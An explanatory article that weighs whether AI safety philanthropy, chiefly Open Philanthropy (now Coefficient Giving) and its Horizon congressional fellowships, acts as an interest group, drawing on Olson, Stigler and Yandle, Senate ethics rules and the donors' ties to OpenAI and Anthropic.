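# Are AI safety funders an interest group? Open Philanthropy, the Horizon fellowships and the "doomer lobby" charge

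## What does it mean to call a philanthropy an interest group?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker and one of the largest funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In October 2023 Politico reported that its grants were helping to pay, through the Horizon fellowship programme, for people who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics of AI regulation have since described the funder and its grantees as a lobby like any other, one that exaggerates the dangers of AI and steers policy to serve its own interests. By September 2026 senior US officials were attacking effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funder's thinking. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the Department of War posted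 the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

An obvious objection to calling philanthropists a special interest is that they are giving a fortune away. Whether it holds depends on what an interest group is, and the most developed account of that comes from economics.

### Public choice theory

Public choice theory applies the tools of economics to politics. It assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own goals much as they would in a market.

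Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interested people in a large group usually won't band together to pursue a common interest. Political scientists had long assumed that they would. Suppose an action costs one member *c* and brings a total gain of *B*, shared equally among *n* members. A member who acts alone receives *B*/*n*, and so has a reason to act only if *B*/*n* is greater than *c*. If the gain is $1 million and the cost is $10,000, each member of a group of ten receives $100,000, which is more than the cost of acting. In a group of a million, each member receives one dollar, so nobody acts, even if every member agrees about the goal.

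This is the free-rider problem. People who benefit whether or not they pay have little reason to pay. The example in Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) is a farmer who would gain from a tariff on imported crops. The tariff would also raise prices for neighbours who paid no dues to the farm lobby. Large groups overcome the problem only with what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed, such as a union's power to make membership a condition of the job. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives and stay unorganised. However, a member with a far larger stake than the rest may find it worthwhile to pay alone, while the others ride free. This exception is relevant where a single couple pays for much of a field.

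In 1971 George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* applied this reasoning to regulators. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no private firm can do, so an industry can gain a great deal by using the state's powers. It may want cash, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Firms know what these favours are worth and, if they are few, can organise to get them. Each consumer loses too little to make it worth finding out. Stigler put the cost of the quotas that then limited oil imports at $5 billion or more a year. Spread over some 200 million Americans, that was about $25 a head, too little to make lobbying worthwhile for most consumers, while the refiners had a strong incentive to lobby. Politicians need votes and resources, and the organised side supplies both. Stigler therefore argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation,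 which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

Two terms belong to this picture. Rent seeking means spending resources to win income through government favour instead of by producing something of value, as when butter producers lobby for restrictions on margarine. Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the firms or groups that it should control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw American airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk carrier between its creation in 1938 and the time when Stigler wrote. (The phrase itself came from others: Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used "regulatory capture" in the article.)

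Stigler's evidence was uneven. The best of it concerns state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and therefore competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks threatened those least) and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A similar test on the licensing of barbers, lawyers and other occupations gave results that Stigler described as not robust.

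Fifty years later the economist Sam Peltzman, writing in ProMarket (2021), judged that the theory explains how regulation operates much better than how it begins. Industries often fight new regulation, then gain influence over it once it exists. In 1970–71 Peltzman sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain hardly lobbied at all. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop it. A few years later, with inflation up and Congress covering railway losses, Ford made the same reform a priority as president. It passed, and the truckers' lobby more or less disintegrated. The episode shows that concentrated interests are strong but do not always win. The distinction between making a rule and running it also matters for AI, where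 much of the fight is over rules that do not yet exist.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

So far the theory has little room for people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government. He had expected businesses to oppose the costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

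His explanation starts from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competition one day a week. Lee observes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough on its own to get the laws passed.

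In Yandle's later account, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, the Baptists make the public moral case and then monitor enforcement, which the bootleggers benefit from without paying for it. The bootleggers supply money by passing on to politicians part of what they expect to earn. Yandle writes that "it takes both," since neither contribution is sufficient alone.

The two groups do not want quite the same law. A Baptist might ban drinking alcohol on Sundays, while a bootlegger wants to ban only legal sales. Yandle therefore looks for the bootlegger's influence in the details of a regulation rather than in its stated aim. For example, the American clean air law of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who would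 otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the West.

In Yandle's model, the Baptists can be sincere and need not even know that the bootleggers exist. A philanthropist who funds advocacy because they believe AI is dangerous is a Baptist. Calling the same philanthropist a bootlegger means claiming that they stand to gain financially.

### The broad and the narrow sense

"Interest group", in its broad sense, covers any organised body that tries to shape policy. Arthur Bentley, whom Olson credits with founding the group theory of politics, held that "there is no group without its interest". Economists have also used the term loosely. Stigler at one point extended his question from industries to any "other group of like-minded people", and Yandle described people like himself, who get satisfaction from making regulation more efficient, as "yet another interest group". In this sense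 a philanthropy that funds policy work is plainly an interest group. The label is accurate but almost uninformative, because it applies equally to churches that take positions on legislation, environmental charities, and the think tanks that argue against AI regulation.

In the narrow sense, an interest group seeks material gain for its members or backers. The theory of rent seeking depends on this sense, which also makes the label an accusation. Anyone who applies it to a funder needs evidence of who would get the money and how a rule the funder supports would bring it to them. The gain might come through the donors' financial ties to AI companies, or through the salaries and careers of the people its grants support. Olson cites Max Weber's observation that an organisation can outlast its purpose because some official makes a living from it.

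Much of the quarrel over AI safety funding comes from confusing these senses. A critic can list grants and fellowships, which shows that the funders are an interest group in the broad sense, and then draw conclusions that follow only from the narrow one. A defender can also show that the donors are not making money and then treat every question about their influence as settled, even though a group with no financial motive may still be powerful, mistaken and unaccountable.

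Olson would have been wary of using his theory to argue either side. He set philanthropic and religious organisations aside because they put other purposes ahead of their members' interests. He wrote that the logic could be stretched to cover them, but that it was "not particularly useful" for that purpose.

### The funder

In 2011 a wealthy couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were launching a foundation called Good Ventures. They sought advice from GiveWell, a research group that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell and Good Ventures set up a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to ask which causes a very large donor should support. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019.

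Good Ventures never hired its own staff. Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. The new name was meant to mark a change in that relationship, since other donors had begun to give through the organization. Those donors still account for the smaller share, over $200 million out of more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

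Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, and a separate legal entity awards them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such entities, including the couple's Good Ventures Foundation; Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity; and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a "social welfare organization", which American tax law allows to lobby far more freely than a charity. The staff who investigate grants work for a limited liability company whose four board members are Tuna, who chairs it, Moskovitz, the chief executive Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell. The main donors therefore help govern the company that advises them, and they also hold two of the four seats at the sister organisation that does the research. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides its main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling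 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and a recent $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the funder's total giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, with $2 billion expected in 2026. AI was a minor part of this for years but no longer is. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). The 2025 figure is about a third of that year's giving. As late as March 2026, the chief executive warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year. AI giving then passed $350 million in August alone, and the funder now expects it to exceed $1 billion for 2026.

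AI's share for 2026 is hard to determine, but it is probably a little under half. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* attributes roughly half of the expected $2 billion to one exceptional item, the pledge for global health charities described in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). That pledge and the over $1 billion for AI already account for the full $2 billion, before counting more than $150 million for biosecurity or anything for farm animals. Either the total will be higher or some of the commitments fall outside the year's count.

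These sums also don't measure spending on political influence. By the chief executive's figures, $157 million went to technical research in 2025, leaving a little under $200 million for security and fieldbuilding together, and much of that has nothing to do with government. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described three aims for the AI programme: finding out what the most advanced systems can do, developing safeguards (which includes paying think tanks to work on policy), and bringing more people into AI safety and governance in government, universities and civil society. The interest-group charge is about the think-tank grants and the placements in government.

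### Effective altruism and the early bet on AI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Smith notes that Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its first employees were sympathetic to the movement. Open Philanthropy still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure, although Berger says that the label now carries "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement.

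The connection helps explain why Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It chose causes by three tests, which Coefficient Giving (2025) restated when it changed its name: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money could achieve. AI catastrophe looked unlikely to most people at the time, but it scored well on the first two tests because the harm would be vast and almost nobody was paying to prevent it. Berger described it to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He was sceptical at first, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that for years she did not share her colleagues' urgency.

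A second part of the case is close to Olson's argument. Coefficient Giving argues that AI companies gain the rewards of more capable systems immediately, while the risks are distant and fall largely on other people, so competition leads the companies to spend too little on safety. The people who would benefit from more safety are numerous and scattered, so by Olson's logic they will not organise, and a wealthy donor has to pay on their behalf. On this view, the philanthropy remedies the imbalance that Stigler described. A critic can accept this argument and still ask who decided that this donor speaks for the public.

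Popular support was not one of the three tests. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but might never win majority support among voters. Voters have since moved closer to the donors on AI. Forlini cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

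## What did Politico report about the Horizon fellows, and how did they and their funder answer?

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023, Bordelon reported that four senators shaping AI legislation each had a staff member whom Open Philanthropy paid through a small non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He described a network that was turning Washington's attention towards remote dangers, possibly at the expense of rules on the harms AI already causes, and that had ties to AI companies which might benefit. The placements and grants are well documented, mostly by Open Philanthropy itself. They show that the fellows had access and the opportunity to influence legislation, but neither Bordelon nor anyone quoted in the article traced a line of any bill to a fellow.

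### From grant to desk

The programme began in 2021 as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, run by the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot. He had earlier helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting many people there with deep technical knowledge who were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Few programmes existed to train them. Zwetsloot had never run a charity and had no legal entity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis.

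Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records the January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 for the first cohort, which supported 15 people. According to Open Philanthropy's list of hosts, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One Senate fellow joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other joined a Commerce subcommittee. Horizon, which Zwetsloot co-founded in 2022, then took over the programme with launch grants from Open Philanthropy.

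Under the 2023 terms in Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, fellows bound for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, and those bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three. They then looked for a host, with interview coaching and introductions to hiring managers from the programme. Each office decided whom to take, and fellows who found no host left the programme. Placements lasted up to a year at first and could be extended to two. The programme paid $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows at think tanks, plus $15,000 towards health care. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists $113,000 and $75,000 for the 2026 cohort. The host office gets an expert without paying a salary, an example of what political scientists call a legislative subsidy.

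Many fellows stay in policy work after the fellowship. An aide told Bordelon that the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full-time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by an adviser to donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service, though it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers. In 2021 Open Philanthropy told applicants that a large part of the value of such programmes came from starting people on careers that included time in government. Counting only current placements therefore understates the programme's reach.

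### The Politico article

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three colleagues for AI legislation: Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Bordelon found a Horizon fellow working for each of the three. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI. Current and former fellows were also at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows.

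The fellowships were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington. It gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation, a much larger research organisation, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Both organisations told Bordelon that funders had no say over their conclusions.

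Any effect on policy has to be inferred. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest, so the choice of topic mattered a great deal. These fears are reasonable, but neither critic described anything a fellow had done. The closest thing to draft legislation in the article is a licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who did not work through Horizon, claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff.

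Raji also called the network "so homogenous in their ideology". That description doesn't fit the first cohort well. According to Open Philanthropy's biographies, one fellow had organised for Data for Black Lives, which Bordelon lists among the groups building a counterweight to the network. Another had studied algorithmic fairness and went to work on equity in government technology. At least three others, though, had worked at institutes devoted to existential or long-term risk.

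The article quotes none of the fellows, but some of the senators' offices answered for them. Heinrich's office said that the senator "is the decider" and that senior staff always supervised the fellow. Young's said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's did not reply. Supervision is a good answer to the charge that outsiders control these offices, but a weaker one to the charge that they influence them, because a junior aide who researches the options still affects which ones a senator considers. Open Philanthropy's own description of congressional placements included "drafting legislation" and educating members.

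### The rules on privately paid staff

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in Fortune four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The claim appears to be wrong about Congress. The Act's text on GovInfo defines federal agencies to include executive agencies, the courts and some congressional bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not list members' offices or committees, although the Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies". Each chamber has its own rules on outside fellows.

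The Senate's rules are stricter. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars private subsidies for Senate work but makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The supervising senator decides whether a programme qualifies. If an outsider pays a fellow who stays longer than four weeks, the senator must publicly report the source and the amount at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. Fellows also "may not work on issues related to the interest(s)" of their funder.

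In the House, an organisation unconnected with the office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing, according to the House Ethics Committee. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, and the House Ethics Committee merely recommends that offices hold them to House rules. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that the House has no way of tracking who pays them. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

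Outside funding of congressional fellows is therefore legal, and POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes it as fairly common. The Senate's ban on working on a funder's interests is a bigger problem for Horizon than anything in the Personnel Act, but Bordelon's article does not mention the ban.

### Conflict of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's congressional oversight work, proposed a similar rule. He told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or advise lawmakers on matters where the funder might gain. He also described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that it was "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees were after money.

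They were partly talking about different things. If "interest" means a financial stake, Stretton's case depends on the donors' links to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the next section examines. If it includes policy goals, almost any Open Philanthropy fellow who worked on AI in the Senate broke the rule. But so does a fellow who works on health policy with money from a health foundation, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation runs a congressional fellowship like that. The Senate guidance does not define "interest", but one passage limits the ban to fellows whose money comes mainly from "a single company, individual, or industry". That probably described Horizon's early fellows, since one couple's foundation had paid for the first cohort and the launch grants came from Open Philanthropy.

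Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's fundraising policy rules out money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows instructions, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. But Stretton's objection doesn't depend on instructions, because a fellow knows who pays and may hope for a later job in a field where the same funder supports many of the employers.

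David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. Routing the money through Horizon looked to him like an attempt to mask its source. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign-policy staff through an only nominally separate foundation. Lazzaro went further and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

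"Covertly" is hard to defend, because Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of the first fellows, and Bordelon took much of the detail on placements from Horizon's website. Skaggs has a better case about the source of Horizon's own money. The Senate guidance asks for the source of a fellow's pay, so a filing could name Horizon without naming its donors. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the first grant, because the figure was "in flux".

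### Selection for beliefs

Zwetsloot and Levine both denied that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team were its consultants. But Bordelon cited a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, the passage about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page.

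The article does not mention stronger evidence from a year earlier. In its 2021 call for the first cohort, Open Philanthropy listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as one of its main criteria. (Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now.) The application form asked how the candidate's interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. When a prospective applicant asked how the scheme differed from older fellowships, the organisers replied that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus. Under the 2023 terms, a fellow could stay for a second period only if Open Philanthropy agreed.

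Zwetsloot may well have picked every fellow without interference, and none of this contradicts what he said about Horizon's practice in 2023. His denial is credible for later cohorts, but it is misleading about the first, which included a fellow in Heinrich's office, because the selection process for that cohort favoured the funder's priorities.

Some donors who worry mainly about existential risk have the opposite complaint, that Horizon does too little for their cause. They point out that it selects fellows for skill in technology policy, and that skilled people may be indifferent to existential risk or oppose the measures these donors favour. Horizon's defenders answer that an organisation which openly recruited believers would place far fewer fellows. Both sides assume that Horizon does not supply reliable support for a particular policy programme, which is some evidence for Zwetsloot's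 account. It is also compatible with a longer-term strategy in which a funder gains because more people in government understand the subject it cares about.

### Why Congress accepts outside fellows

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice. The office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its studies. Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed it in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, a team at the Government Accountability Office took on part of the work in 2019 and has grown to more than 100 staff, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, does not consider it a full replacement.

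Industry fills much of the gap. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…*, found in October that no member of the House appeared to have a personal aide who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Committees have more technical staff, but most personal aides cover AI alongside several other subjects.

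Horizon is one of several organisations that supply outside experts to government. TechCongress has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2016. Its founder, Travis Moore, was an aide to a congressman who needed a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's technical questions, so he asked a large technology company and felt "deeply uncomfortable" doing so. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run science fellowships for half a century and placed more than 270 people across Congress and the agencies in 2023.

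*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) covered a new group of six AI fellows at AAAS. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the program at a dinner in July, and by October the fellows were in the Senate. Two of them worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. AAAS said that the companies chose neither the fellows nor the offices, and Horizon had said much the same of Open Philanthropy.

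Stretton objected to this arrangement too, and the conflict of interest is clearer, because the companies would have to obey any rules the Senate wrote. If "interest" means financial interest, the AAAS scheme is a worse case than Horizon. TechCongress is more independent than either. It began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also avoids fellowships tied to one technology, and Moore regards an applicant who wants to work only on AI as "a red flag". Horizon recruits specifically for AI and biotechnology, the two technologies that most concern its original funder.

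Even sympathetic observers regard the fellowships as a stopgap. Kosar objects that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Moore told Bordelon that about two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could. Zwetsloot also said he hoped for a day when such programmes "are no longer necessary".

### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown and found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about 39% of the total. Horizon spent only $4.2 million that year, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so the grant would have covered almost three years at that rate. Good Ventures' real share could be higher, because millions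 more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy clients without having to name them. Other early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

The latest call for applicants, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers places for 2027 and describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. For comparison, TechCongress (2026) brought in 16 fellows this January. Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, with grants of up to $100,000 each for people who want to work on AI policy.

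In late 2025 the charge returned in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, this time over export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls, as do many national-security conservatives. In its own profiles, Horizon described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had worked on "supporting export controls", and another who had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. The newspaper also pointed to Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

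The two profiles are better evidence than anything in the 2023 article, because they show fellows working on a policy that many in the funder's movement favour. But they don't show that the funding made a difference, since export controls are part of both offices' normal work and whoever filled those posts would probably have dealt with them. The evidence on the GAIN AI Act is weaker still, because it is only that a fellow worked in the office of a senator who later introduced it.

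Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call Horizon partisan. The split is weaker evidence on whether Horizon advances a cause, since anyone who wanted a law on AI would need votes from both parties. As in 2023, no fellow spoke under their own name. An unnamed person close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and the Examiner noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

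## Is there a "doomer lobby", and does it profit from the rules it supports?

"Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics who speak of a "doomer lobby" usually claim that the funders of AI safety profit from the rules they support, that they run the groups they pay as a single network, and that their money manufactured the public's worry about AI. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The donors do have ties to AI companies, and one of those ties is now worth billions of dollars, though apparently not to the donors personally. One fortune dominates the field, but nobody has shown that the people who advise on spending it give orders to the groups it funds. The claim about public opinion has the least evidence.

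### Andreessen's bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, summarized his argument as Baptists spreading a moral panic about AI and bootleggers taking advantage of it. Andreessen's main bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too.

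The argument about chief executives is standard public choice theory. The argument about grantees stretches Yandle's term "bootlegger", which means someone who profits from the rule itself. A researcher on a grant is paid because the donor is concerned, whether or not a law passes. A law that solved the problem might even end the grants. William Niskanen's 1971 theory of bureaucracy fits grantees better. Niskanen assumed that officials gain pay, staff and prestige from larger budgets, which gives them a reason to overstate the need for their work. AI safety groups have the same incentive. It might lead them to exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't explain why they would want rules that favour a particular company.

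Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and new rules could make those investments less valuable. Anyone who doubts safety researchers because of their grants has a similar reason to doubt investors, but we can't judge whose argument is right from their financial interests.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike their grantees, the donors have had direct dealings with two of the companies that any AI law would regulate. Bordelon described most of these ties in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later ran it, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Asana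 and OpenAI also shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. But the $30 million was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, so it gave Open Philanthropy access to OpenAI without a claim on its profits.

The links to Anthropic are closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once roomed with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He has since joined the company. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, a few months after Open Philanthropy's two grants to RAND.

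Levine denied that money motivated any of this and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz did have a financial interest, and promised in 2023 that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work."

He seems to have kept that promise. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Levine, speaking for the couple, would not name the nonprofit. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, identifies it as the Good Ventures Foundation. He values the stake at $500 million in early 2025 and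 more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Neither the couple nor the foundation has confirmed this.

If the transfer happened as Levine describes, the couple cannot keep the gain, so the simplest form of the bootlegger charge fails. A weaker form remains, because whoever holds the shares can give away more when Anthropic does well, and people who care about a cause usually want a larger budget for it. Refusing to name the holder makes this harder to judge and seems inconsistent with the funder's usual practice of publishing its grants.

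Moskovitz, however, told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A general slowdown would probably make an AI company less valuable, unless the slowdown held back its rivals more.

### Anthropic's coming donors

Moskovitz's stake is small compared with what Anthropic's own people may soon give. The company's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is 16 times as much as Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Many employees also plan to donate but cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

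Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, though a good deal probably will, given who these donors are. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early this year, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) These donors would have a clearer conflict of interest than Moskovitz, because they work for a company that their grantees may need to criticise, and many would still own its shares. One member of an effective altruism forum warned that groups taking the money could look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

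Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of two organisations likely to handle much of the new giving. He told Alexander Berger that some people saw it as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied, adding that he didn't think his organisation had the same personal stakes as the companies' leaders. That fairly describes Berger's position, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's marriage and job, or the prospect that Anthropic's staff will become major clients.

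Anthropic is also setting up a fund of its own with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using that equity for lobbying or political giving anywhere in the world. The promise doesn't bind founders and employees who give their own money.

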